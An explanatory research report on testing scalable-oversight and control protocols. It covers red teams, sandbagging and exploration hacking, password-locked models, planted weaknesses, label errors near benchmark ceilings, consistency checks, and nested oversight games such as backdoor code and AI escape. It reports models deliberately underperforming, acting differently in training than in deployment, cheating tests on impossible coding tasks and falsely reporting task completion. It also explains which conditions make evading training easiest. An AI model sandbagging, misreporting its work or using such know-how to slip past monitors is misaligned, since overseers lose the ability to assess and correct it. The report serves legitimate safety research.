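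A red team that trains a language model can also fall short by stopping too early, choosing poor training settings or trying only one kind of attack. METR's *gpt-oss methodology review* (2025) illustrates some of what outside reviewers look for. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed OpenAI's attempts to find out how dangerous its openly released gpt-oss models could become if someone fine-tuned them for harm. Its requests included training data closer to one of the biology tests and plots of how scores changed as the models used more computation to answer.

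Another request was to separate failures due to refusal from failures due to lack of ability, a distinction that also matters when testing oversight. If a hostile copy is made from a model trained to be honest, it may refuse to write sabotaged code. A red team that counts those refusals as failed attacks will overrate the overseer, which had no sabotaged code to judge.

### A model that holds back

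A larger budget may not help if the model is sandbagging. A misaligned model that knows of a weakness in the oversight could leave it alone during the test and exploit it in real use. Shlegeris and Greenblatt considered this objection in their 2023 proposal.

Redwood Research's *Misalignment and Strategic Underperformance* distinguishes between a model that hides an ability and one that avoids acquiring it. Hidden abilities are the main threat to an adversarial test, because a model that has never learned to get bad work past the overseer can't do so in real use either, unless it learns how in the meantime.

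Training normally makes sandbagging difficult, because whenever a model slips and does well, the reward makes it more likely to do well again. But reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that the model tries. In *exploration hacking*, the model deliberately avoids trying the behaviour that training would reinforce. Redwood's example is a model that discovered an unknown security flaw in Linux while training on its source code. Developers later reward it for breaking into Linux machines, but it never uses the flaw, so training can't reinforce using it.

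Suppose a training run includes 100,000 attempts. If the model uses its best attack once in 1,000 attempts, training can reinforce about 100 successes. If it uses the attack once in ten million, the run has only about a 1% chance of including even one.

According to Redwood Research, exploration hacking is easiest when the model already knows the successful action and that action is very different from unsuccessful ones. A secret password that gets another copy of the model to approve bad work meets both conditions. A slightly misleading explanation doesn't, because random variation will make some explanations more misleading than others, and training can reinforce those. A failed attack is therefore better evidence against weaknesses that a model can exploit gradually than against secret collusion.

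### Eliciting an ability or estimating it

*Capability elicitation* means getting a model to perform as well as it can, even if it would rather underperform. Shlegeris and Greenblatt count elicitation as successful if, after training, the model earns as much reward on average as it would if it were trying to do well. *Capability estimation* only requires working out how well the model would do if it tried, which is easier because experimenters can extrapolate from other models without making this one cooperate.

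Suppose three smaller models from the same family learn to get bad code past reviewers in 10%, 20% and 30% of attempts, but the largest manages only 5%. The trend suggests a rate closer to 40%. In Redwood Research's *Notes on countermeasures for exploration hacking (aka sandbagging)*, Greenblatt describes this pattern, in which performance rises with model size and then falls, as a possible sign of sandbagging. The estimate gives the blue team a reason to distrust the 5%, but they need to elicit the attack to learn which weakness to fix.

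In 2023, Shlegeris and Greenblatt thought elicitation seemed feasible in most important settings, except when reward is extremely sparse, such as when the model would have to reveal a secret phrase that tells its copies when to rebel. Joe Carlsmith proposes a similar but more general claim in *The “no sandbagging on checkable tasks” hypothesis*. He hypothesizes that if a model isn't wildly superhuman and can do a task, and people can check whether the task has been done, then with rare exceptions they can get the model to do it using existing training techniques.

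If the hypothesis is true, it gives the red team much of what it needs, because a good proxy failure makes a successful attack easy to check. But it covers only abilities the model has, and the rare exceptions might include the attacks developers fear most.

### Password-locked models

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, an early experiment on elicitation, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) hid the abilities themselves, so they knew exactly what there was to recover. They trained models to perform well only when the prompt contained a password, and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They put a wrong password in 80% of the examples on which the models were supposed to do badly, so that the models wouldn't perform well in response to just any odd phrase. They then tried to recover the hidden ability without the password.

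The main tasks were programming, mathematics, multiple-choice questions and explaining what was wrong with code. On tasks with long answers, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because each answer contains little information. Fine-tuning on demonstrations from one subject also tended to recover performance in others, even when each subject had its own password.

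Poor demonstrations were less useful. When the demonstrations came from Llama 7B, a fairly weak model, the locked models ended up better than Llama 7B but often far below what they could do with the password. More demonstrations didn't close the gap.

The researchers also tried reinforcement learning with a reward for correct answers but no demonstrations. This recovered most of the hidden ability in programming and code criticism when the locked model's visible performance started out good enough. In mathematics, the locked model imitated such a weak model that training found too few correct solutions to reinforce. These models weren't deliberately avoiding good answers during training, so the result shows that reinforcement learning can fail even when a model isn't trying to defeat it. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) trained models to resist reinforcement learning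 on purpose. The models withstood it, but fine-tuning on good examples again recovered the hidden abilities.

Password locks may be easier to undo than real sandbagging because the researchers had recently trained the models to do well with the password. In a toy task, small models that had learned the lock from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models that had learned it through fine-tuning, though the total was still small.

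In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested whether a blue team of investigators could tell sandbagging models from innocent ones. A red team at the UK AI Security Institute and its partners prepared five models: two that sandbagged and three harmless decoys with odd habits. The blue team classified only one of the five correctly without training the models, and two when it could fine-tune them.

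Fine-tuning on a single correct demonstration restored the full performance of both sandbagging models. But it sometimes improved the decoys too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been holding back. This ambiguity matters little to a red team that wants the strongest possible attack, because the team only has to recover the ability, whatever was suppressing it.

### The missing demonstrations

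The red team lacks good demonstrations, which for its purposes are examples of bad work that the protocol approves. If the experimenters had a supply of these, they would already know that the protocol was inadequate. Demonstrations are the most reliable remedy for sandbagging, but they are therefore least available when the protocol stops every attack that people can think of.

The red team could use attacks on a weaker version of the protocol as demonstrations. The results on password locks suggest that these might also work for the real protocol, since demonstrations in one subject unlocked performance in others. But Taylor and colleagues found that training models on tasks where they were not sandbagging did not restore their performance on tasks where they were. One possible explanation is that demonstrations have to contradict the model's existing behaviour. If the model already attacks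 the weaker protocol, demonstrations of those attacks may not change its refusal to attack the real one.

Human demonstrations are also limited because, as Redwood Research explains, fine-tuning can guarantee performance only up to the level of the examples or the model's ability to imitate them, whichever is lower. A model that learns from human attacks may still know a better attack that no person would think of. The post *An empirical study of methods for SFTing opaque reasoning* warns that future models may reason in idiosyncratic English or without words, in which case people couldn't write examples of the reasoning for them to copy.

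### Training away sandbagging with weak supervision

A 2026 study by Ryd and colleagues tested elicitation with supervisors much weaker than the model. According to The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models from intentionally playing dumb*, their red team trained OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b to give plausible but deliberately wrong answers when instructed to, and it did so in up to 90% of cases. The tasks were Olympiad mathematics, science questions and programming problems.

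The blue team had to recover the model's true performance with help from GPT-4o-mini, a weak supervisor, or Llama 3.1 8B, a very weak one. It also had ten answers that it knew to be correct. The red team knew the blue team's methods and could prepare the model to resist them. The Decoder gives these figures for the share of the model's true performance that each method recovered:

| Training | Performance recovered |
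|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the weak supervisor's answers | 85% to 94% |
| Fine-tuning on the very weak supervisor's answers, mathematics | 40% |
| Fine-tuning on ten verified answers | 83% to 99% |
| Reinforcement learning alone | Almost always failed |
| Fine-tuning on a supervisor's answers, then reinforcement learning | 88% to 99%, even with the very weak supervisor |

Reinforcement learning failed for different reasons depending on the source of the reward. The model learned to write convincing wrong answers when a weak supervisor supplied the reward, so its reward rose but its accuracy did not improve. When the reward came from the ten verified answers, the model never produced an answer good enough to reinforce. Fine-tuning broke its habit of answering wrongly, and it began to produce some correct answers that reinforcement learning could build on.

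Earlier work on weak-to-strong training used models that weren't trying to underperform, so this study addresses the harder case that PGR leaves out. For a red team, fine-tuning before reinforcement learning looks like a sensible way to get past exploration hacking, and ten good examples may be enough. But the study's ten examples were correct answers to questions that people can check, not attacks that had already defeated the protocol.

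Reinforcement learning with a weak supervisor failed because training produced bad answers that the supervisor approved. A red team testing that supervisor would have counted the same result as a success. A model can evidently hide its skill at mathematics while showing considerable skill at deception, so experimenters have to test for the particular ability they care about.

The method was much less effective when the model could distinguish training from deployment. With the very weak supervisor, recovery fell from 88% to 36% in mathematics and from 99% to 60% in science. In some runs, the model learned to answer correctly in training but kept sandbagging in deployment. A red team can tolerate this to some extent, because an attack that appears only during training still exposes the weakness. It is more serious for developers who rely on an AI critic, which might report flaws during training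 and overlook them in use.

### Planting a known weakness

The experimenters can test the red team's ability by checking whether it finds a weakness they already know exists. Zimmermann and colleagues developed such a test for attacks on image classifiers. For each image, they made some copies with changes well below the permitted limit and others with changes exactly at the limit. They then replaced the classifier's last layer with one trained to put the two groups in different classes. This guaranteed that the copies at the limit were adversarial examples, which any adequate attack should be able to find.

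Zimmermann and colleagues also tried random changes, with about as many attempts as the attack used. If random changes succeed nearly as often as the attack, the planted examples are too easy to find for the test to be informative. In 11 of the 13 published defences they examined, the original researchers' attack failed the test. Later attacks had already broken nine of those defences, and Zimmermann and colleagues found that stronger attacks broke the other two.

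No one seems to have published a test of this kind for an oversight protocol with human judges. The closest example is the Codenames experiment in *Evaluating Oversight Robustness with Incentivized Reward Hacking*, where the researchers programmed flaws into the overseers. Under consultancy, the trained model did much less damage than a simple search did, so anyone relying on the trained model would have underestimated a known flaw.

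The same idea could be applied to a protocol in which engineers review code with the help of an AI critic. This is a proposed application of the image test, not a reported result:

1. The experimenters choose a type of bug, such as mistakes in handling time zones, and secretly delete the critic's comments about it before the engineers see them. They leave the rest of the protocol unchanged.
2. They submit a few changes that contain such bugs, to confirm that the engineers approve them and that a more careful check rates them as seriously flawed. They also confirm that the model can write such bugs when someone openly asks for them.
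3. The red team attacks the altered protocol with its usual methods and budget, without knowing about the gap.
4. The experimenters draw the same number of changes from a copy without hostile training. If these slip through the gap about as often, the gap was too easy to find.

They would repeat this with different gaps and include some runs with the unaltered protocol, so that the red team couldn't assume that a gap existed. Suppose the red team finds 17 of 20 planted gaps, the 85% success rate from the start of this section. A failed attack on the real protocol would then lower the probability of a weakness from 50% to 13%. With only 20 gaps, however, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 62% to 97%, which would put the remaining probability between about 3% and 28%. If the red team finds only six gaps, its failure against the real protocol is weak evidence that the protocol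 works, although the protocol may still be good.

The calculation also assumes that real weaknesses are about as hard to find as planted ones. Experimenters can plant only weaknesses that they can imagine, so a high score is necessary for trusting the red team but not sufficient. If a protocol has several safeguards, experimenters need to plant weaknesses in each one. Zimmermann and colleagues had a similar concern that, when a defence included a separate detector, an attack could pass the basic test while ignoring the detector, so they added a second test that such an attack would fail.

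A planted gap that the model has to discover tests the red team's search, but a sandbagging model could exploit that gap and still hide a real weakness. Experimenters could use a password lock to test whether the red team can overcome sandbagging. They would teach a copy of the model about a gap, train it not to exploit the gap unless a password appears, and give it to the red team without the password. If the red team can't get the copy to exploit the gap, its failure against the real protocol is poor evidence that the protocol works. Success would be less conclusive, since an artificial lock may be easier to break than a model's own sandbagging strategy.

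Planted flaws could also help with critics that hold back. In the Redwood Research notes, Greenblatt suggests training critics and debaters intensively to point out flaws that people have inserted. This might not draw out criticisms that no human could have made. But a critic may stay silent about a planted flaw because it wrongly thinks only an AI could have noticed it, and training can correct that silence. Greenblatt hopes such corrections would make the critic hold back less in general. The password experiments are some evidence against this happening quickly, though those models probably didn't understand that they were sandbagging.

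## Where correct answers come from when models surpass experts

Every measure so far needs a source of correct answers, and in many experiments that source was a human expert. This works as long as the expert is better at the task than the overseen model. Once the model is as good as the expert, experimenters can't assume that the model is wrong when the two disagree.

### GPQA and the experiments it still supports

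GPQA is a set of difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry that David Rein and colleagues built in 2023 for research on oversight. According to Rein's post hosted by NYU, experts wrote the questions, then two other experts in the same field and three skilled non-experts tried to answer each one. The experts were right 65% of the time. The non-experts were right only 34% of the time, although they could search the web and spent over 35 minutes per question on average. Guessing among the four options would have given 25%. The gap between experts and non-experts was easily wide enough for sandwiching experiments.

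That room no longer exists for frontier models. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, an independent ranking, gave GPT-6 Astra the top score of 96.3%. According to Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* page, the company no longer runs the test on new models because their scores don't differ enough to separate them. The experts' 65% isn't a fair comparison, because it applies to the complete set and Diamond is a subset of 198 questions. Rein's team kept a question in Diamond only if both experts had answered it correctly, or if one had and the other had made a demonstrable mistake.

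A score of 96.3% means about seven wrong answers, so an experiment testing how well a protocol catches the model's own mistakes would have only seven to study. If the judge caught five of the seven, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 29% to 96%. Some of the seven may also be errors in the answer key rather than the model's.

The dataset is still useful with weaker models. An experimenter can have a model that gets 40% of the questions right judge the answers of an older model that gets 60% right, then score the verdicts against the answer key. Human non-experts do no better on the questions than they did in 2023, so they can still judge debates in which the experimenter tells a frontier model which answer to defend. Those debates test how well judges resist lies told on request, which may differ from the mistakes a model makes by itself.

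A model used as a judge may have seen the questions before. *The Metanym Game* (2026) points out that GPQA is public and that newer, larger models may have had more exposure to it in training. A judge that remembers the answers isn't at a disadvantage. Experimenters can check for this by recording the judge's answer before the debate, as *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* did.

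### Label errors near the ceiling

When the experts who checked GPQA disagreed with a question's writer, they admitted in a quarter of cases that the mistake was theirs. Counting those cases as agreement raises expert agreement from 65% to 74%, so up to 26% of the questions in the complete set may be flawed. Rein treats the agreement rate as a ceiling, because a model that scores well above it is probably getting better at predicting the question writers' mistakes. He thinks the Diamond subset contains few errors, but he hasn't measured how many.

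Careful experts can badly underestimate their own error rate. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems that professional mathematicians wrote and vetted. When Epoch AI, which runs the dataset, published *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, it knew of uncorrected errors in 2% of the problems and used 10% as a cautious estimate of the error rate. In May 2026, an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, according to Epoch's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page. After human review, Epoch's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) put the share of problems with errors at 42%. Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, which left 338.

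Like FrontierMath, Humanity's Last Exam was written by experts and appears to contain wrong answers. Gabor's *Every Benchmark is Broken* cites a finding by FutureHouse researchers that about 30% of the exam's chemistry and biology answers are probably wrong.

The FrontierMath corrections raised scores but left the ranking of models broadly similar, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which relays Epoch's posts. This is reassuring for judging which of two models is better, but less so for oversight experiments, where both protocols may be close to the ceiling.

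Suppose judges give right-or-wrong verdicts on 400 answers under Protocol A and on a different 400 under Protocol B. In each set, 20 of the labels (5%) are wrong.

| | Protocol A | Protocol B |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 99% | 96% |
| Measured accuracy, wrong labels fall at random | 94.1% | 91.4% |
| Measured accuracy, B's judges share the experts' mistakes | 94% | 99% |

In the second row, the gap shrinks only from 3 points to 2.7, but chance affects both scores more. With correct labels, the gap would be 2.7 standard errors, which is clearly significant. With the wrong labels, it is 1.5, and the experimenter would report no clear difference, even though B's judges make four times as many mistakes as A's.

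In the third row, the wrong labels reflect a misconception that B's judges also hold. All 16 of B's mistakes fall on wrongly labelled answers, where they match the key and count as correct. A's judges do not share the misconception, so they are marked wrong on those answers, and the worse protocol scores five points higher. A perfect judge would score 95%, so B's 99% should raise suspicion, but only for someone who knows the key's error rate.

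The third row is the most worrying as models improve, because people usually find wrong labels by rechecking the questions on which good models disagree with the answer key. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) used this approach on fifteen sets of questions, and warns that it can miss a bad question if every model agrees with the key's wrong answer. If developers use the overseen model, or a similar one, to correct the labels, the mistakes that remain will be the ones the model shares.

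### Programs and formal proofs

Experimenters can avoid human answer keys by choosing tasks whose answers a computer can check. Elasky and colleagues did this with programming problems and puzzles. The method also works on problems that no expert has solved. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) collects 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026. An AI system scores by proving or disproving a conjecture in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step of a proof. With a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra settled 3% of them. According to Epoch AI (2026), people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 by late October.

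Conjectures like these could support an oversight experiment without an expert. Judges would hear a debate about whether a conjecture is true before anyone had proved it, and the experimenters would score the judges once a proof appeared. But they could score judges only on the conjectures that someone settled, which are likely to be the easier ones.

A proof checker also can't check whether the formal statement means what the mathematician intended, or whether the result is worth having. The same limit applies when the program tests an AI model. In *Foundation Models for Oversight*, Steinhardt (2026) proposes training an oversight assistant on the results of huge numbers of small programs that run experiments on a model. He argues that such data can never be wrong, because anyone can get the true answer by running the program.

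One of his examples tests for sandbagging. The program gives a model the same tasks with and without a label saying that they are a safety evaluation. Another model rates the technical skill of the replies from 0 to 10, and the program reports whether the average falls by more than 1.5 points when the label is present. Running the program settles that question, but a person must still judge whether such a fall amounts to sandbagging and whether the rating model can recognise skilful work. Relying on programs for correct answers therefore leaves out tasks where the hard part is deciding what to check.

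### Outcomes that become known later

Some correct answers become available with time. A forecast comes true or doesn't, and a research question that was open when a model's training data ended may have been answered by the time of the experiment. Bowkis and colleagues recommend using such completed research as a stand-in for harder judgements, and suggest giving agents the notes and code from partway through a finished project to see how well they continue the work. Terekhov and colleagues used later papers this way to test oversight of research proposals. Weaker models are also convenient here because their training data ends earlier, so more results have appeared since.

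The answers are only as reliable as the field that produced them. Where hypotheses are hard to test, as in psychology, later papers can repeat an earlier mistake. A single outcome is also weak evidence of whether a probability was right. If a model gives an event a 70% chance and the event doesn't happen, the forecast may still have been sensible, so experimenters need many forecasts to score a judge.

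Some predictions can never be checked because somebody acted on them. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) gives the example of a court that jails a suspect because a model predicts another crime. Nobody will learn what the suspect would have done if released. The same problem affects advice that people reject and warnings of disasters that people then act to prevent. Waiting for the outcome also doesn't help when the outcome is the catastrophe that oversight was supposed to stop.

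### Errors that experts annotate or plant

An expert who plants a flaw in a solution knows where it is, even if other experts would struggle to find it. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) presents five datasets of long solutions in medicine, mathematics, science, coding and Lojban, with expert notes on the errors in the flawed ones. Some of the errors are planted and others are mistakes that models made. One dataset, GPQA Diamond Plus, has 191 correct and 191 flawed solutions to GPQA questions, so GPQA remains useful even if models get the final answers right.

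The notes let an experimenter check whether a judge who rejects a solution has found the real error. This is a stricter test than judge accuracy. On GPQA Diamond Plus, GPT-4o was about as good as Claude Opus 4 at telling correct solutions from flawed ones, but worse at identifying the error. A judge who rejects flawed solutions for the wrong reasons may stop rejecting them when the problems get harder.

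| Solutions | Best model identifies the error | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Medical questions | 80% | 34%, one clinician |
| GPQA Diamond Plus | 69% | 79%, the model o3 when given a correct solution as well |
| Arguments about code that reach the right verdict for a wrong reason | 40% | 26%, human experts |
| Lojban questions | 87% | 87%, one expert |

The models dated from 2024 and 2025 and current ones may do better, so the comparisons matter more than the scores. A single clinician agreed with the recorded error only about a third of the time, and the medical dataset bases its ground truth on several clinicians' views. Even o3, given a correct solution, often disagreed with the author about where the first error was. Another model decided whether two descriptions of an error matched, which adds some inaccuracy to the results. Recchia and colleagues suggest using the datasets with a weak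 model as the judge and a stronger but imperfect one as the overseen model, and they found several tasks on which existing models were far enough apart in ability for this.

They concede that planted flaws are somewhat artificial and may not resemble those of a deceptive model. Planting flaws can also produce wrong labels. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) describes cases in which benchmark builders put an error into a detailed answer and paired it with a correct but very terse one. The terse answer is labeled as better, but the detailed one may serve the reader better despite its error.

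An experimenter can also set a task that has no solution, so that any claim of success is false. Bowkis and colleagues cite the model developers' figures for impossible coding tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and in 29% of samples GPT-5.5 falsely reported that it had finished.

Planted errors and impossible tasks still require someone who understands the subject well enough to know that the rest of the solution is sound, or that the task can't be done. They don't cover work beyond every expert's ability, or mistakes no expert would think of making.

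### Contradictions between a model's answers

Two of a model's answers can prove that it is wrong even if nobody knows which one is the mistake. In Fluri and colleagues' formulation, if some inputs stand in relation *P*, their true answers must stand in relation *Q*. If the model's answers don't, at least one is wrong. For example, the probabilities that an event happens and that it doesn't must add up to one.

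"Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks" tested Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays chess far better than any person. Leela rates positions from −1, a certain loss, to 1, a certain win. Rotating or mirroring a position without pawns or castling changes nothing about the game, but it changed Leela's rating by more than 0.5 in 0.09% of 200,000 such positions. In one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning, recommended a move, and then put Black's chance at zero after that move. A search for inconsistent positions found up to nine times as many large failures as random sampling did.

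Language models were much less consistent. GPT-4's probabilities for an event and its opposite added up to less than 0.8 or more than 1.2 in 10.9% of cases. GPT-3.5 made bail decisions for 1,560 suspects, and in 78 cases it denied bail but would have granted it if the suspect's record had been worse.

These models are old, and newer ones may contradict themselves less, but that doesn't mean they will be right more often. A forecaster that answers 50% to every question, including conditional ones, has no information about the events, yet it passes three of the four forecasting checks that Fluri and colleagues used: the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to one, rewording a question doesn't change the answer, and the probabilities obey Bayes' rule. A model that lies consistently would also pass these checks.

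Training against the checks may also fix only the failures those checks detect. When the researchers told GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite, the rate of large failures fell from 10.9% to 2.9% on opposites but rose from 12.5% to 17.3% on reworded questions.

Contradictions can give a lower bound on a judge's error rate, as in the red-team test with two approved copies that disagree. If a judge sees 1,000 pairs of incompatible claims in separate sessions and approves both claims in 80 of the pairs, at least 80 of the 2,000 verdicts (4%) are wrong, and the real rate could be far higher. The method also works only when people can state how the answers to different questions constrain each other, which excludes most judgements about whether an argument is convincing or a plan is wise.

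### Why checkable tasks may mislead

Researchers choose tasks that they can score, but the property that makes a task easy to score may also make it easy to oversee. A critic can win a debate by pointing to one failed test if that test shows that a program is wrong, but has nothing as decisive to point to when only long and careful judgement could show that a conclusion is wrong. Elasky and colleagues therefore propose their single-critique protocol, which needs few resources, only for domains where a program can verify the answer.

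Bowkis and colleagues apply this worry to AI alignment research, much of which developers hope to hand over to AI agents. They distinguish *crisp* tasks, such as proving a theorem, from *fuzzy* ones that lack clear criteria. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise. For example, people can't define good writing but recognise it fairly reliably, so models' progress in writing doesn't show that they are learning to do fuzzy tasks that people misjudge.

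Many tasks in alignment research are of this harder kind. Researchers can't safely put an advanced model in a position to do serious harm and watch what happens, so they test substitutes, such as how honestly it answers questions or how it behaves in artificial settings. They then have to infer from the results how the model would behave in real use. A program can verify that the experiment ran correctly, but it can't verify that this inference is sound.

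Someone also has to combine the results. Suppose an assessor starts with even odds that a new model is scheming, which here means covertly pursuing a hidden objective. Ten papers each report a result that is twice as likely if the model isn't scheming as if it is. If the papers are independent, the odds against scheming become 2¹⁰ to 1, and the probability of scheming falls to about 0.1%. If all ten rest on the same assumption about how models work, so that the last nine add no evidence, the odds are only 2 to 1 and the probability is 33%. A judge could find no mistake in any paper and still approve a safety assessment that understates the probability of scheming by a factor of more than 300.

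Debate breaks a claim into parts that a judge can settle one by one, but Bowkis and colleagues argue that existing oversight protocols have no good way to put those parts back together when they are uncertain and correlated. In most sciences, later work would eventually expose a mistake in recombining them, but in alignment research the mistake might lead developers to deploy a dangerous model before anyone noticed.

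Some informal evidence suggests that skill at gradable work doesn't always come with good judgement. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the blogger thezvi wrote in November 2026 that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems and is very good at producing what an AI grader will like, but struggles to work out what the user wanted. This is one reviewer's impression rather than a measurement.

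Better tests can still keep some ground truth. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) suggests submitting AI work to contests and journals where people already judge each other, although this again relies on human judgement, which may be wrong. Bowkis and colleagues propose asking agents to predict sets of correlated events whose outcomes are known, which would directly test whether they can combine related evidence. They also suggest having a red team hide errors in a whole collection of papers and measuring how many a blue team finds with AI help. Both tests are closer to assessing a model's safety than a programming problem is, but somebody would still have to judge whether success on them carries over to that task.

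## Whether today's measurements predict oversight of superhuman systems

Someone who has tested an oversight protocol might claim that it works for this model in this setting, which is what Shlegeris and Greenblatt call local adequacy. Or they might claim that it will go on working as models improve. A single score can support only the narrower claim. Suppose experimenters measure judge accuracy under two protocols, with overseen models that are slightly, moderately and far more capable than the judge:

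| | Slightly more capable | Moderately more capable | Far more capable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protocol A | 95% | 88% | 60% |
| Protocol B | 86% | 85% | 84% |

Protocol A is the better choice when the model is only slightly more capable than its judge, but experimenters who tested only that model would miss that A fails with more capable ones. Testing all three models helps, but B might still fail with a fourth.

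Experimenters can turn most of the measures in earlier sections into trends by repeating them with a range of models. Khan and colleagues found that judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, and the slope of ASD against expected agent score is meant to capture a similar effect. PGR trends differ by task. Larger students recovered more of the gap on language questions and less on chess puzzles, so a developer who cares about some other task, such as safety research, can't tell which of these it will resemble. Results from the adversarial test generalize least, because next year's model may be able to use tricks that this one can't.

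### Separate ratings for overseer and overseen

Engels and his co-authors made the most direct attempt to measure such a trend. They had language models play four games in which one side, the *Guard*, tries to oversee the other, the *Houdini*. Each model got one rating as a Guard and another as a Houdini, since a model that is good at hiding a flaw may be bad at spotting one. If the ratings of the two players are E_G and E_H, then

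chance that the Guard wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400)).

The researchers plotted these game ratings against general ability, which they measured with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the replies of two chatbots and vote for the better one. They expected a curve with three parts. Models too weak to play would all have the same low game rating. Above some level of general ability *g*₁, the game rating would rise in a straight line, by α points for each point of general ability. Above a higher level *g*₂, models would play as well as anyone can, and the rating would stop rising.

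They first tried this curve on a simple counting game with a known winning strategy. The models wrote programs that played the game against each other, and the ratings roughly followed the curve's three parts, with some deviations among the weaker models. For the oversight games, they used a statistical criterion to decide whether the data justified the full curve or only a simpler one, such as a straight line.

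| Game | How the Houdini wins | Guard's rating as general ability rises | Houdini's rating as general ability rises | Estimated success of oversight at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | A secret killer among five villagers survives until only one villager is left | Rises, more steeply than the Houdini's | Rises | 13.5% |
| Debate | The judge sides with the wrong debater | Rises on three of four question sets | Roughly constant | 51.7% |
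| Backdoor code | A hidden flaw works and the reviewer misses it | Rises slightly | Rises steeply | 10.0% |
| War game | The narrator rules that an AI has escaped from its developer | Rises | Roughly constant | 9.4% |

Debate's lead in the last column is misleading because a judge who guessed at random would be right half the time, while a player who acted at random would almost never win the other games. At a 400-point gap, the judge is estimated to do hardly better than chance.

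The 400-point gap is also larger than any in the experiment, where Arena ratings ranged from 1103 for a small Llama model to 1377 for a version of GPT-4o, a difference of 274 points. The success rates in the table come from extending the fitted lines past that range and assume the lines never level off. Small errors in the slopes can therefore change the rates substantially. If the Houdini's true slope were 0.25 higher than the fitted one, its rating would be 100 points higher than estimated after a 400-point rise in general ability, and a Guard with an estimated 50% chance of winning would have a 36% chance.

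The researchers ran most of the games between February and April 2025. Much stronger models now exist, and checking whether their ratings fall on the original fitted lines would test the method better than the fit to the original data does.

### Chains in which each model oversees the next

Engels and his co-authors also studied *nested scalable oversight*, in which a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of a stronger one still. Oversight has to succeed at every step, so they multiply the probabilities of success at each step. The success rates in the table assume the best number of steps for each game.

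Adding links makes each one less likely to fail but creates more links that could fail. In this example, the total gap is 600 points, and each point of general ability is worth one point in the game for both players. The Guard would be 500 points ahead of a Houdini with the same general ability in one version, and level with it in the other.

| Links | Gap per link | Guard 500 ahead: each link | Guard 500 ahead: whole chain | Level: each link | Level: whole chain |
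|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 | 36% | 36% | 3% | 3% |
| 2 | 300 | 76% | 58% | 15% | 2% |
| 3 | 200 | 85% | 61% | 24% | 1% |
| 6 | 100 | 91% | 56% | 36% | 0.2% |

When the game favours the Guard, three links nearly double the chance of success, but adding a sixth lowers it. When neither player has an advantage at equal ability, every added link lowers the chance, a result Engels et al. prove in general. Chaining therefore can't make up for a protocol that gives the overseer no advantage at equal ability.

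In Mafia, debate and the war game, the Guard's rating rises faster than the Houdini's, so longer chains help more as the target model gets stronger. In backdoor code, however, the Guard starts ahead but the Houdini catches up, so two links are best over a middle range of gaps and one link is best at larger gaps.

Multiplying the chances assumes that the links are independent. If all three links in the example failed in exactly the same cases, the chain would succeed 85% of the time instead of 61%. If a weakness that one overseer missed made the next overseer less reliable, the chain would succeed less than 61% of the time. The risk of failure also grows with each new chain. If a developer built one for each generation of models, and each had a 10% chance of failing, the chance that none had failed would drop below half by the seventh generation.

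A more basic problem is that winning a game doesn't produce a trustworthy overseer. A reviewer who catches a backdoor learns that the model writes backdoors, but the developer still has to train that model until it can be relied on to review the next model. None of the four games includes this training.

### What the game ratings measure

The backdoor game looks most like real oversight work. The Houdini altered a solution to a competitive programming problem so that it still passed the original tests but gave a wrong answer to one chosen input. The Guard then read the code, without comments, and decided whether it contained a backdoor. More capable models won more often as Houdinis because they produced more working backdoors. When Engels and his co-authors looked only at backdoors that worked, those from stronger models were no more likely to get past the Guard, so the higher win rate does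 not show that stronger models were better at deception.

The steep line for this game therefore mainly reflects programming skill. Once models can write a working backdoor every time, that source of improvement runs out. They might then stop improving or start writing subtler backdoors, and we can't tell which from the line. The backdoors were also short and often obvious to people, whereas a real attack might involve several files.

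In the war game, the AI and its monitor each sent a list of planned actions to a narrator, played by Gemini 2.0 Flash. After five simulated months, the narrator decided whether the AI had escaped. More capable AIs did not escape more often. The researchers suggest this is because all the models used similar strategies, but the result would be the same if the narrator couldn't tell a brilliant plan from a crude one. The narrator's habits clearly shaped the stories. In 12% of transcripts, for example, the scientist the AI tried to manipulate was called Dr. Anya Sharma. Also, a model that describes a clever escape may not be able to carry one out.

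The debate result is more encouraging, since judges improved with general ability while debaters gained no advantage over them. The debaters' rating stayed constant partly because of the format, in which each argued against an opponent. The test also assumed that the debaters would oppose each other instead of colluding. The improvement in judges helps only if developers can make the judge more capable as the debaters improve. They can do this if the judge is a model they trust, but a human judge's ability stays the same.

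The scale for general ability may not extend to superhuman systems. A Chatbot Arena rating depends on people noticing which of two replies is better. If voters can't understand either reply, two systems could differ greatly in ability and still receive similar ratings. Researchers would then need another measure of the gap, and the slopes estimated from Arena ratings would not apply to it.

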